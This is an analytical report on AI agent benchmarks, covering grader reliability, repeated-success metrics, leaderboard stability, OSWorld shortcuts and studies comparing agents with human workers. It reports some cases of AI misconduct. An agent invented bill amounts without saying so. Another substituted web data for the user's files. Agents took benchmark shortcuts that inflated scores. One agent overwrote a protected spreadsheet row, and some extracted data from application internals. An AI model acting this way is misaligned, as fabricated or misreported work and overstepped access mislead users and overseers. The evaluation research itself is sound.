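The detector found 331 cases among 494 successful attempts at Frontier Science (67.0%) and 24 among 36 at AutoLab (66.7%). No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%, and five sets of recordings had no cases. In total, the detector found 431 cases, or 18% of the recordings, but without Frontier Science the total is 100 in 1,891, or about 5%. These rates don't describe the benchmarks as a whole, because for five of the benchmarks Shao and colleagues examined only recordings that already looked suspicious.

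The effect on scores is the difference between an agent's score with the shortcut and its score without it. This comparison was possible in five cases, and the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Frontier Science, attempts that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the rest. The largest difference came from an empty submission that received full marks. All five cases are known failures, so they show how much scores can be inflated but not the typical amount.

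Whether a shortcut is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. A company would be pleased if its agent found the answer in a published paper instead of spending a day working it out. The Frontier Science scores may be fair evidence that agents can find and use research, but they are much weaker evidence that agents can solve unsolved problems.

### How reliable AI judges are

Many benchmarks use an AI model as the grader, and their developers usually defend it by showing that it agrees with people. Raw agreement can be misleading. If two graders each pass 90% of attempts at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

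κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If those two graders agreed on 91% of attempts, kappa would be only 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two graders.

The best comparisons report figures for both the AI judge and people grading the same work. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a software design benchmark, two people marked 852 criteria that AI judges had also marked. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives results for WebVoyager, an older judge that grades web tasks from screenshots. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on 30 industrial maintenance tasks.

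| Work graded | AI judge | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Software design (*SLR-Eval*) | κ = 0.74 | κ = 0.75 |
| Web tasks (Rosset and colleagues) | κ = 0.70 | About the same |
| Industrial maintenance (Patel and colleagues) | α = 0.61 | α = 0.74 to 0.82 |

In the first two cases, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But a good result on one set of attempts may not carry over to another. WebVoyager's figure comes from its original test on 300 tasks. When Rosset and colleagues tried WebVoyager's judge on newer recordings, it passed at least 45% of the attempts that people had marked as failures. Another judge, WebJudge, passed at least 22%.

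Errors of this kind also understate differences between agents. Suppose a judge passes every real success and 45% of failures. An agent that succeeds at 50% of tasks would score 72.5%, and one that succeeds at 20% would score 56%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 16.5.

Rosset and colleagues built a judge that reduced false passes to between 1% and 8% and agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. It writes its criteria before it sees the attempt, because judges that do both at once tend to fit the criteria to what the agent did. For each criterion, it picks the most relevant screenshots and gives them more weight than the agent's own account. It scores how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that does everything right until a website requires a password it doesn't have gets full marks for its work but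 fails on the outcome.

AI judges also differ in whether they tend to be too strict or too lenient. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three people graded 100 attempts and failed 56 of them by majority vote. One AI judge, Claude Sonnet, passed only two of those 56, while another passed 10. The benchmark uses Sonnet to avoid overestimating agents, even if that means underestimating them. This suits a forecast of usefulness but not a test of the limits of a model's ability.

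How well an AI judge agrees with people depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 text summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the difference. They may have valued different things than the experts did. The study covers summaries and not agents' work, but designers of a benchmark for office agents also have to choose whose ratings the judge should match, such as those of accountants or of the managers who read their reports.

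In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement between graders corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share in the whole field may be different. Caban also points out that graders can agree perfectly about an unrealistic test. In tau-bench, for example, an AI model plays the customer, and one study found that changing this model moved agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Graders could all agree on what happened in those conversations without noticing that real customers behave differently.

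### Succeeding every time

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row, averaged over all tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent try, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running every task more than k times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the formula. If an agent succeeds in c out of m tries at a task, the estimate for that task is

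C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of m. For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five tries, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for two in a row is 60%. Nobody can do this calculation from a single run, and single runs are still common in published results.

The 43% also assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. For an agent with this average, pass^8 can range from 43% to 90%, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks.

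Real agents' failures tend to cluster in particular tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports newer results for Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark, again with 20 tries at each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its tries, and its estimated pass^20 was 46.9%. If its chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, pass^20 would have been about 0.002%. So it gets many tasks right almost every time, and a company that knew which ones could safely give it more of that work.

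Other agents are much less consistent. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success but second by pass^20. Coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026) showed a similar drop, solving a third to a half as many tasks in all three tries as they solved at least once.

### Public scores, hidden scores and rankings

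Developers can adjust an agent until it does well on the tasks they can see. A hidden set of tasks shows whether the improvement carries over. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, led by IBM researchers, that compared agents' performance on visible and hidden tasks. The agents handled maintenance tasks for industrial equipment, such as diagnosing faults and writing work orders. Of the 149 teams that registered, only 11 completed the competition's two tracks and received a final rank.

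All teams had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track they could improve how the system planned its work, and in the execution track they could improve how it carried out a fixed plan. They developed their systems on 11 public tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden tasks, which involved types of equipment the teams had not seen.

The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for the 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for the 13 teams in the execution track. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. In the execution track, the team with the highest public score had 72.7% on the public evaluation and 45.5% on the hidden one, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

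A sample of 13 teams is too small to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which has the same lead author, gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result "suggestive only". The interval rules out a close match between the two rankings, but not a moderate one.

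A match was also hard to detect in this competition. With 11 tasks, each task was worth about nine points, and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. If a team has a roughly even chance of succeeding at each task, luck alone gives its score a standard error of about 15 points. The teams also shared a model and a plan, so the real differences between their systems were probably small. Picking each team's best public entry also favours entries that were lucky on the public tasks.

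The winner depended on how the organisers calculated the score. One part of the final score was meant to count for 10%, but the organisers had left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect on the total. Correcting this would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

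*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), a study of eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, found that results on a selection of a benchmark's tasks predicted agents' ranks on the whole benchmark more consistently than their scores. The study tested these predictions in several settings, including on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds and agents that came out later. With the best method of choosing tasks, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across these settings. Predictions of scores accounted for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest setting, but for 65% when the scaffold was new and 54% when Ndzomga split the agents at random.

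These results don't contradict the competition's. Ndzomga compared agents that used many different models, some far better than others, so the agents' order was easier to recover. The selected tasks also came from the same benchmark whose ranking they were used to predict, whereas the competition's hidden tasks were new.

Ndzomga's data also help explain why 11 tasks are too few. In five of the eight benchmarks, the average correlation between agents' results on any two tasks was between 0.08 and 0.17. If the average is r, the expected correlation between agents' scores on two separate sets of n similar tasks is nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). With 11 tasks in each set and an r of 0.1, the expected correlation is only 0.55, even if both sets test exactly the same ability.

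A large gap between two agents on a long benchmark will probably remain after a change of scaffold, even if both scores change. But tasks selected from the benchmark use the same graders as the full benchmark. If those graders accept shortcuts or reject good work, the ranking can be just as stable and still place the weaker agent first.

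## Screen-based tests taken by agents that can write code

Computer-use benchmarks test agents on tasks in ordinary desktop software. People operate this software with a mouse and keyboard, but an agent can often produce the same end state by writing a short program. Whether this shortcut deserves full credit depends on what the benchmark is for, so better graders can't settle the question.

### How OSWorld works

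*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind. Each of its 369 tasks runs on a Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer that starts the task in the same condition every time. The machine's programs include the Chrome browser, the GIMP image editor and LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. A setup script often opens files and windows first, so the agent starts partway through a job. The agent then receives an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of the open presentation.

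At each step, the agent gets a screenshot, a text list of the items on the screen, or both. It responds with Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys, such as click(300, 540) to click one point on the screen. The agent can also wait, declare the task finished, or declare it impossible, which is the right answer for 30 of the tasks. After the agent stops, a script checks the relevant part of the end state, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, regardless of how the agent got there.

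Under these rules, the agent can use the keyboard to open a terminal, a window for typed commands, and write and run a program there instead of relying on menus and buttons.

In 2024, computer science students who were new to the software completed about 72% of the tasks, and the median task took them 112 seconds. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.2%, working from the text list without seeing the screen. No model completed more than 5.8% from screenshots alone. *OSWorld 2.0* has since reported a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a corrected version of the benchmark. This is higher than the students' score, but it doesn't show that agents outperform experienced users, because the students were beginners and took the uncorrected test.

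### What the tasks require

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 361 of the tasks one by one. The other eight need Google Drive, and most evaluations leave them out. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some of these explicitly require one, such as a request to force a frozen program to quit from the command line. Others, such as installing an extension in a code editor, are easy to do in either a terminal or the graphical interface. Another 30% are meant to be done through the graphical interface, but an agent can replace much of that work with commands and Python scripts.

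The review also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the user asks to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet, and the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. In another, the user asks for rental cars between two dates, and the grader requires a pickup time of noon, which the user never mentioned. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the user asks for the cheapest hotel in New York, and the grader checks for particular elements in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign could make the task impossible to pass.

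One of the review's two authors classified every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The percentages reflect how often both agreed on a classification. The authors don't report the sample size or how often they disagreed, so the figures are approximate. The figures for terminals and scripts describe what agents could do, which may differ from what they did.

If 45% of the tasks allow a way around much of the interface, two agents with the same score can differ widely in how well they use it. Suppose that, out of every 100 tasks, one agent passes all 45 of these and 22 of the other 55, while another passes 30 of the 45 and 37 of the 55. Both score 67%, but the first passes 40% of the tasks that need the interface and the second passes 67%. A company whose software can be operated only through its graphical interface should much prefer the second agent.

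Some agents write scripts to complete screen-based tests. Epoch AI noted that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the OSWorld leaderboard than agents with only a mouse and keyboard. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 had no such tool but still downloaded two Python packages for handling tables and used them to organise contact details in a spreadsheet.

### Filling blank cells by mouse and by script

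In one OSWorld task, the agent must fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 of an open spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The range contains 120 cells.

Suppose a spreadsheet column contains 20 separate gaps. To fill one with the mouse, the agent finds it in a screenshot, drags from the value above the gap to the last blank cell, and presses a shortcut that copies that value down. Filling all 20 gaps and saving the file takes at least 41 actions. If the agent drags one row too far, it overwrites a real value.

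To use a script, the agent first works out which file is open. It then runs a short Python program that goes down each column from the second row and fills each blank cell with the value above it. Because the program works from top to bottom, it also fills gaps several cells deep. The same program would work with more gaps or another 3,000 rows. The agent must then reload the spreadsheet, because the open window still holds the old version and saving it would overwrite the changes.

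The script is the better method for this job because it fills the cells the user asked for faster and with less risk of a slip. It is a shortcut only if the benchmark is meant to test whether agents can operate a spreadsheet through its graphical interface. In that case the task lacks what Zhu and colleagues call task validity, because an agent can solve it without that ability. OSWorld's graders check only the result, so its scores measure whether agents get the work done and shouldn't be read as a measure of how well they use a screen.

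A grader that checks the end state can still depend on how the agent reached it. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that can send commands directly to the virtual machine without opening a terminal window. Some graders inspect the terminal's history, so the developers had to copy the commands into it for the agent to get credit.

### Comparing the two routes on the same tasks

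Researchers can separate the ability to use a screen from the ability to write code by giving agents the same tasks with different tools. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports results for one agent on 244 OSWorld tasks, first with the screen only and then with a command line as well. The agent completed 41 more tasks with the command line, a gain of about 17 percentage points. The comparison left out OSWorld's operating system tasks, where typed commands are most natural, so the gain came from applications that people normally operate by mouse.

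*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) ran a stricter comparison, with 440 tasks in 18 applications. One group of agents could use only the screen, and the other only a set of ready-made commands for each application. Both groups had the same instructions, starting files and graders. The best screen agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%.

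The commands limited the second group's performance. In a sample of 80 failures by the best command agent, Zhou and colleagues traced about 75 to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. The pass rate rose to 69.3% after they repaired the commands, but they used the graders' requirements to guide the repairs, so this figure is an upper bound on what better commands could achieve.

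The better route also depended on the application. The screen agent did better on web tasks (88.2% against 35.3%) and presentations (78.1% against 46.9%), while the command agent, even before the repairs, did better on text documents (64.1% against 51.3%) and 3D design (67.3% against 46.9%). Zhou and colleagues banned direct edits to files, so an agent that filled the blank cells with its own Python script would have broken the rules. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform if it could write any code.

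Other comparisons also depend on which tasks the researchers choose. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command-line agent beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks, but the researchers picked those tasks to suit commands. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that screen agents passed more often than the command-line agent on 343 desktop tasks suitable for both, although the command-line agent took only 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 and 622 for two screen agents.

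Outside an experiment, there is usually no reason to limit an agent to either the screen or commands. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use both, includes a task with 12 system settings to change. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the first few in a settings window, then switched to commands for the remaining ten because clicking through them would have been slow. It went back to the screen for the three screenshots the task required as evidence. *CUA-Master* (2026) reports that its agent scored 43.9 on WeaveBench with both, 11.5 with commands only and 6.6 with the screen only. These gaps are unusually large because WeaveBench's tasks mix the two kinds of work. On OSWorld 2.0, the main benefit of using both was that the agent needed 43.8% fewer steps.

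### OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld-MCP

XLANG Lab, the university group behind OSWorld, released a corrected version of the benchmark in July 2025. According to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months on more than 300 reported problems. Websites had changed or had begun to block automated visitors. Some instructions were unclear, such as one to fill "all blank cells" without giving a range. Some graders rejected valid solutions. The team mostly repaired the graders and avoided changing the tasks where it could.

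Some of the problems arose because agents found solutions the graders had not anticipated. For instance, the team had marked a request to customise the background of a code editor as impossible because the editor has no such setting, but agents found extensions that could do it. XLANG Lab dealt with such problems partly by accepting more solutions and partly by adding limits to the instructions, such as "using only built-in features". These limits make grading fairer, but they also make the test less like real work, since a user who wants a new background is unlikely to care whether it comes from an extension.

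The best system at the release, CoAct-1, could both click and write code, and it scored 60.8%. XLANG Lab kept editing the tasks afterwards, and Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed again. Part of the rise in scores from 12% to 83.5% may therefore come from repairs to the test.

OSWorld-Verified also still contains errors. In their audit of failed attempts, Dong and colleagues checked 57 from this benchmark and judged ten of the verdicts wrong. In eight cases, the grader had rejected a valid solution. In the other two, the task itself was broken; one asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. Such errors matter more as scores rise, and Claude Opus 4.8 leaves only 16.5% of the tasks unsolved.

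In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) argued that it is unfair to compare agents that have software tools with agents that have only a screen. They gave every agent the same 158 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Each tool performs an operation, such as adding a sheet to a spreadsheet, in one step, and the agent can choose at each step between a tool and the mouse. Reviewers judged that tools would make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient.

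With a limit of 15 steps, the tools raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4%. With a limit of 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet, which was already much better at using the screen, improved only from 40.1% to 43.3%, but its average number of steps fell from 24.7 to 20.1. The gains may be larger than they would be in office work, because some of the tools began as o3's own solutions to OSWorld tasks, although Jia and colleagues removed tools that fitted only one task.

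They also concluded that agents don't use tools enough, since the highest "tool invocation rate" was only 36.3%. But the low rate mostly reflects failed tasks. It counts a task only if the agent made the right choice about using tools and also passed, so it can never be higher than the agent's score. Claude 4 Sonnet had the 36.3% rate and a score of 43.3%, so it made the expected choice in about 84% of the tasks it passed.

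### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as tasks in the original OSWorld. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guide, match receipts in an email account to bank charges, find an employee's details in an old report, and respond to a new email that changes the claim partway through. The benchmark includes its own copies of 31 websites, such as an email service and a bank, so changes to live sites can't break those parts of the tasks.

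The original OSWorld mostly gave a pass or a fail. OSWorld 2.0 reports the share of tasks that an agent completes in full and also a partial score based on its checkpoints. These are some of the results on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
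| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result when the benchmark came out, so the top completion rate has more than doubled within months. The two columns also show that most failures are not near misses, since Claude Opus 5's overall average of 77.7% means it must have earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. A second leaderboard entry for Claude Opus 5 with the same effort setting completed 31.4% of tasks, so small differences between other models may not mean much.

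OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also reports the time per task. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and had a partial score of 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same tasks. OpenAI used a subset that works without internet access and simulated the delays, so these results don't belong in the table above. GPT-6 Astra's 40-minute average includes tasks that it left unfinished, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1.6 hours that people need.

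Even in the new version, scores depend on how much code an agent may use. *OSWorld 2.0* says the benchmark mainly evaluates how agents operate the graphical interface. Yet 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, files and direct connections to software, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen. Developers also add their own tools. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can run commands directly in the virtual machine, whereas agents in the main official results typically have only screen actions.

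Agents can cause damage when they work behind the visible interface. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside a spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible spreadsheet and left the row intact, but missed one of the approvals. The team also reviewed all 216 runs by these two models for safety and found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. Some extracted data from a web application's internals when they ran into an obstacle. An employer might object to that even if they welcomed a script that fills blank cells.

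One part of the analysis deals with such cases well. For each difficulty built into a task, the team recorded whether the agent handled it, failed because of it, or never faced it. Taking a shortcut around a difficulty counts as never facing it, so the agent's success isn't treated as evidence that it can handle that difficulty.

### How long a task agents can do through a screen

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared horizons across several kinds of work. Horizons for visual computer use, represented by OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. The horizon on METR's main software tasks was then about 100 minutes, which implies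 one to two and a half minutes for computer use. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind.

METR suggested that inaccurate mouse clicks might explain the gap on OSWorld, but noted that this might not account for the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read the page's code. The estimate was also rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it used a standard formula for how success falls with task length:

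P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR assumed a β of about 0.6, the average for the main software tasks.

The 2025 figures are now far out of date. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took the median 1.6 hours, the same formula would give Claude Opus 5 a horizon of about 74 minutes from its better leaderboard entry and 39 minutes from the other. This crude calculation includes whatever the agent did with code, but it suggests that agents have moved from tasks of a minute or two to tasks of around an hour.

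Horizons on software tasks have grown too, so a gap may remain. On its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Task length may also be a poor guide to difficulty on screen-based tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* found that only 11% of the tasks people finish in under 30 minutes were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. One booking task has a pop-up that keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

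### When the work has to go through the screen

Some software can be used only through its screen. An old insurance system may have no interface for other programs, and a supplier's website may let customers place orders only through its forms. *ClawGUI* (2026) points out that an agent that works through the screen can use any application, however it is built. People can also watch the agent and step in, which is hard to do when it works through commands.

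Sometimes the result is visual, so the agent has to look at it. A script can put text on a slide, but someone still needs to check that the text fits. The interface may also enforce the company's rules. If a purchasing system requires a manager's approval before it accepts an order, an agent that writes the order directly into the database skips that approval.

Other screens are designed to require a person's involvement. In tests on more than 100 real phones, permission requests and checks for human users interrupted Qwen-UI-Agent's work. The system asks the user to confirm payments and hands over control when a website requires proof that a human is present. A screen-only test suits jobs like these. For work on files in a shared folder, a test predicts performance better if it lets the agent write scripts and checks that it hasn't damaged anything else in the files.

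## Recordings of agents and people doing the same work

A score rarely shows why an agent failed a task. The agent may have done the work well but had trouble with a file format, or it may have skipped part of the work and submitted something that looks complete. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* by recording people and agents doing the same 16 tasks.

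The team started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and found 287 occupations with suitable computer-based tasks. They chose five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation (which includes administrative work), writing and design. They estimate that these skills affect 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. They left out communication and decision-making because they wanted to study workers acting alone. Most of the 16 tasks come from TheAgentCompany, and all use its checkpoint system for grading.

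For each task, the team hired three freelancers with relevant experience through the online marketplace Upwork. The 48 freelancers could use any software, including AI tools. The team also ran four agent set-ups on every task. Two were commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus. The other two used OpenHands, an open-source scaffold designed mainly for coding, with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 as the model.

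### From clicks to workflow steps

The recording tool saved each mouse and keyboard action along with a screenshot, so at first every typed letter counted as an action. The team then merged consecutive keystrokes and consecutive scrolls into single actions, and turned any two clicks within 0.1 seconds into a double-click. This cut the average human recording from about 5,831 actions to 981. The agents averaged 34, partly because an agent can type an entire file in one action.

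A program then compared each screenshot with the next, pixel by pixel. A large difference, such as when the screen switched from a browser to a code editor, marked a possible boundary between steps. But zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels, so this method produced too many steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 therefore merged neighbouring segments that belonged together. For example, widening columns and adding borders in Excel became part of one formatting step. The model also wrote a goal for each step and grouped small steps into larger ones.

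To compare two workflows, the model paired steps that did the same thing, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand. The match rate is the share of all steps in both workflows that are paired. If a person takes six steps, an agent takes four, and there are three pairs, then six of the ten steps are paired and the match rate is 60%.

Wang and colleagues report that 83.0% of human and agent steps matched, and that nearly all of those came in the same order. Their appendix gives a match rate of 74.6% across all pairs of people and agents, and 84.4% when the agent reached the end and the person worked without AI. Two people doing the same task matched at 83.5%, so at the level of these steps, a capable agent's workflow resembles a person's about as closely as another person's does. Design was the exception, with a match rate of 72.1% that was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

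### Code for nearly everything

The agents used very different tools from the people. For a task that ended in a slide presentation, people worked in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents mostly wrote Python and typed commands. Agents used programming tools 93.8% of the time according to the main text, and 100% according to the appendix. The two figures probably differ because some OpenHands runs stalled while looking for files, before the real work began.

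Agents wrote code even for visual design. When asked for a company landing page, OpenHands running on GPT-4o drew a picture with a Python image library, while OpenHands running on Claude wrote a web page in HTML. In another design run, ChatGPT Agent tried Figma, a design program that people operate by mouse, but went back to code after spending many steps working out the interface.

The team also compared the smaller steps inside each matched pair. Agents matched 34.9% of these steps when the person had also used a program, but 7.1% when the person had not.

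Writing code is often a sensible way to do such work. A script can solve some OSWorld tasks, for example. When Zhou and colleagues compared screen agents with command agents, the command agents did well on visual design because many of those tasks mainly involve setting the properties of shapes and connectors. But an agent that writes code still has to open the finished file to check how it looks.

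### Success, speed and cost

The success rates below are percentages based on the checkpoints:

| Skill (number of tasks) | People | Agent average | OpenHands, GPT-4o | OpenHands, Claude | ChatGPT Agent | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis (4) | 82.3 | 52.1 | 34.4 | 40.6 | 61.5 | 71.9 |
| Engineering (4) | 91.7 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 41.7 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| Computation (4) | 71.5 | 49.3 | 29.5 | 42.0 | 58.5 | 67.4 |
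| Writing (2) | 94.4 | 64.6 | 50.0 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Design (2) | 91.7 | 60.6 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| All tasks (16) | 84.6 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 50.3 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

Engineering has the widest gap, which is surprising because developers put so much effort into coding agents. Wang and colleagues point out that these tasks also involved setting up software and starting servers, and that ChatGPT Agent had trouble getting into the test websites. Without engineering, the overall gap shrinks from 37 points to about 28.

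The paper's introduction describes the agents as 88.3% to 96.6% faster, but the higher figure refers to the number of actions. Agents took 88.6% less time across all tasks, and 88.3% less on tasks that both they and the people completed. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude (90.4% less). These figures exclude the cost of checking the agents' work. If checking and repairs cost more than about $22 per task, OpenHands with Claude would be more expensive than the freelancers.

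About a quarter of the freelancers' own workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while people who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to verify and debug the results. But the slower group seems to have included only about three people, so the second figure is very weak evidence.

### Copying bills into a spreadsheet

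One task was to copy the figures from images of bills into an Excel file. A person opened the bills one at a time, read the amounts, typed them in and then combined them. An agent had trouble reading the images. It entered made-up but plausible amounts in the spreadsheet and didn't mention this, even in its displayed reasoning. Every later step depended on reading the bills, which the agent had skipped.

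The researchers' toolkit can miss this kind of omission. In one case, it described a step as writing a script to extract data from five receipts, when the agent had made up five entries. The matching procedure compares these descriptions, so it could pair an invented entry with a person's genuine one. The match rates may therefore overstate how much of the human work the agents did.

The difficult part of the bills task was reading the numbers from the pictures rather than writing them to Excel. One freelancer also tried to automate the reading with text-recognition software, but got poor results and gave up. When the researchers gave the agent a human workflow to follow, it went through the bills one by one and completed the spreadsheet correctly. So the original problem was at least partly the agent's method, not just an inability to read the images.

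Other conversion errors came at the end of a task. Agents tend to draft documents in formats that programs handle easily, such as Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) or HTML, while employers usually want Word or PowerPoint files. Wang and colleagues report that the conversion often caused failures because agents couldn't access the necessary software or couldn't use it properly, but they don't give a failure rate.

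### Poor formatting or missing work

These failures may mean that agents are competent at the work but bad at human formats, or that they skip work and produce files that only look finished.

The failed conversions to Word and PowerPoint support the first reading, as does a data analysis task on which Manus got stuck looking for files in a shared drive. After a person fetched the files, Manus completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The agents' documents also looked plainer than those of the freelancers, who took more care over fonts, layout and colour. An agent with direct access to a company's data might avoid many of these problems.

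The invented bill amounts support the second reading, and so does a task in which an agent had to write a report from company filings supplied by the user. The agent couldn't extract the numbers from the PDF files, so it used copies it found on the web instead. The filings were public, so this may have done no harm. With a company's private accounts, the same habit could produce a well-presented report based on the wrong figures.

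Calculation errors affected 37.5% of the data analysis cases, but they don't clearly support either reading. Wang and colleagues attribute them mainly to false assumptions about the instructions, such as grouping entries by date without being asked. A person who does all the work can make the same mistake.

The study doesn't count every type of fault across all the tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the 37-point gap each of the two interpretations explains. But the bills are evidence against the idea that agents would do well if they could skip the human paperwork, because the agent invented the data even though the images of the bills were the raw inputs. A company that receives its bills electronically would avoid this particular problem.

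The study is also small, with only two tasks each for writing and design. The freelancers had relevant experience, but the team didn't control for their level of expertise, and regular employees would know the company and its files better. The grading programs check for particular results and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, may miss other valid ones. Two of the three people who made landing pages adapted them to phones and tablets, which no agent did, but a grader with a fixed list of requirements may give no credit for this extra quality.

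### Agents in 2026

The agents in the study date from 2025, and newer ones don't all rely on code to the same degree. *MyPCBench* (2026) gave six models both a mouse and a command line for 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer. Commands made up 51.9% of GPT-5.5's actions, 23.9% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 0.8% of Qwen 3.5 35B's. Claude took most of its actions through the screen and had the best results of the six. But it used commands at least once in 84% of its runs, so it would look code-first in a study that recorded only whether an agent used any code.

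An agent can also use the screen to check work it has done with code. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes an agent that processes files with commands and then inspects the output on screen. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), agents explore a running application and write their own version of it. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra, worked mainly through the graphical interface. Those tasks are designed to require both screen and code, so they are weak evidence of which one the model would choose in ordinary office work.

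Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, compared people with agents that worked through the screen on 30 tasks. They found that the two groups pursued similar goals with different clicks and keystrokes. One agent ended with the most common human goal in 96.7% of its recordings. But agents often left out steps that people took, such as correcting mistakes, looking for help or closing extra windows.

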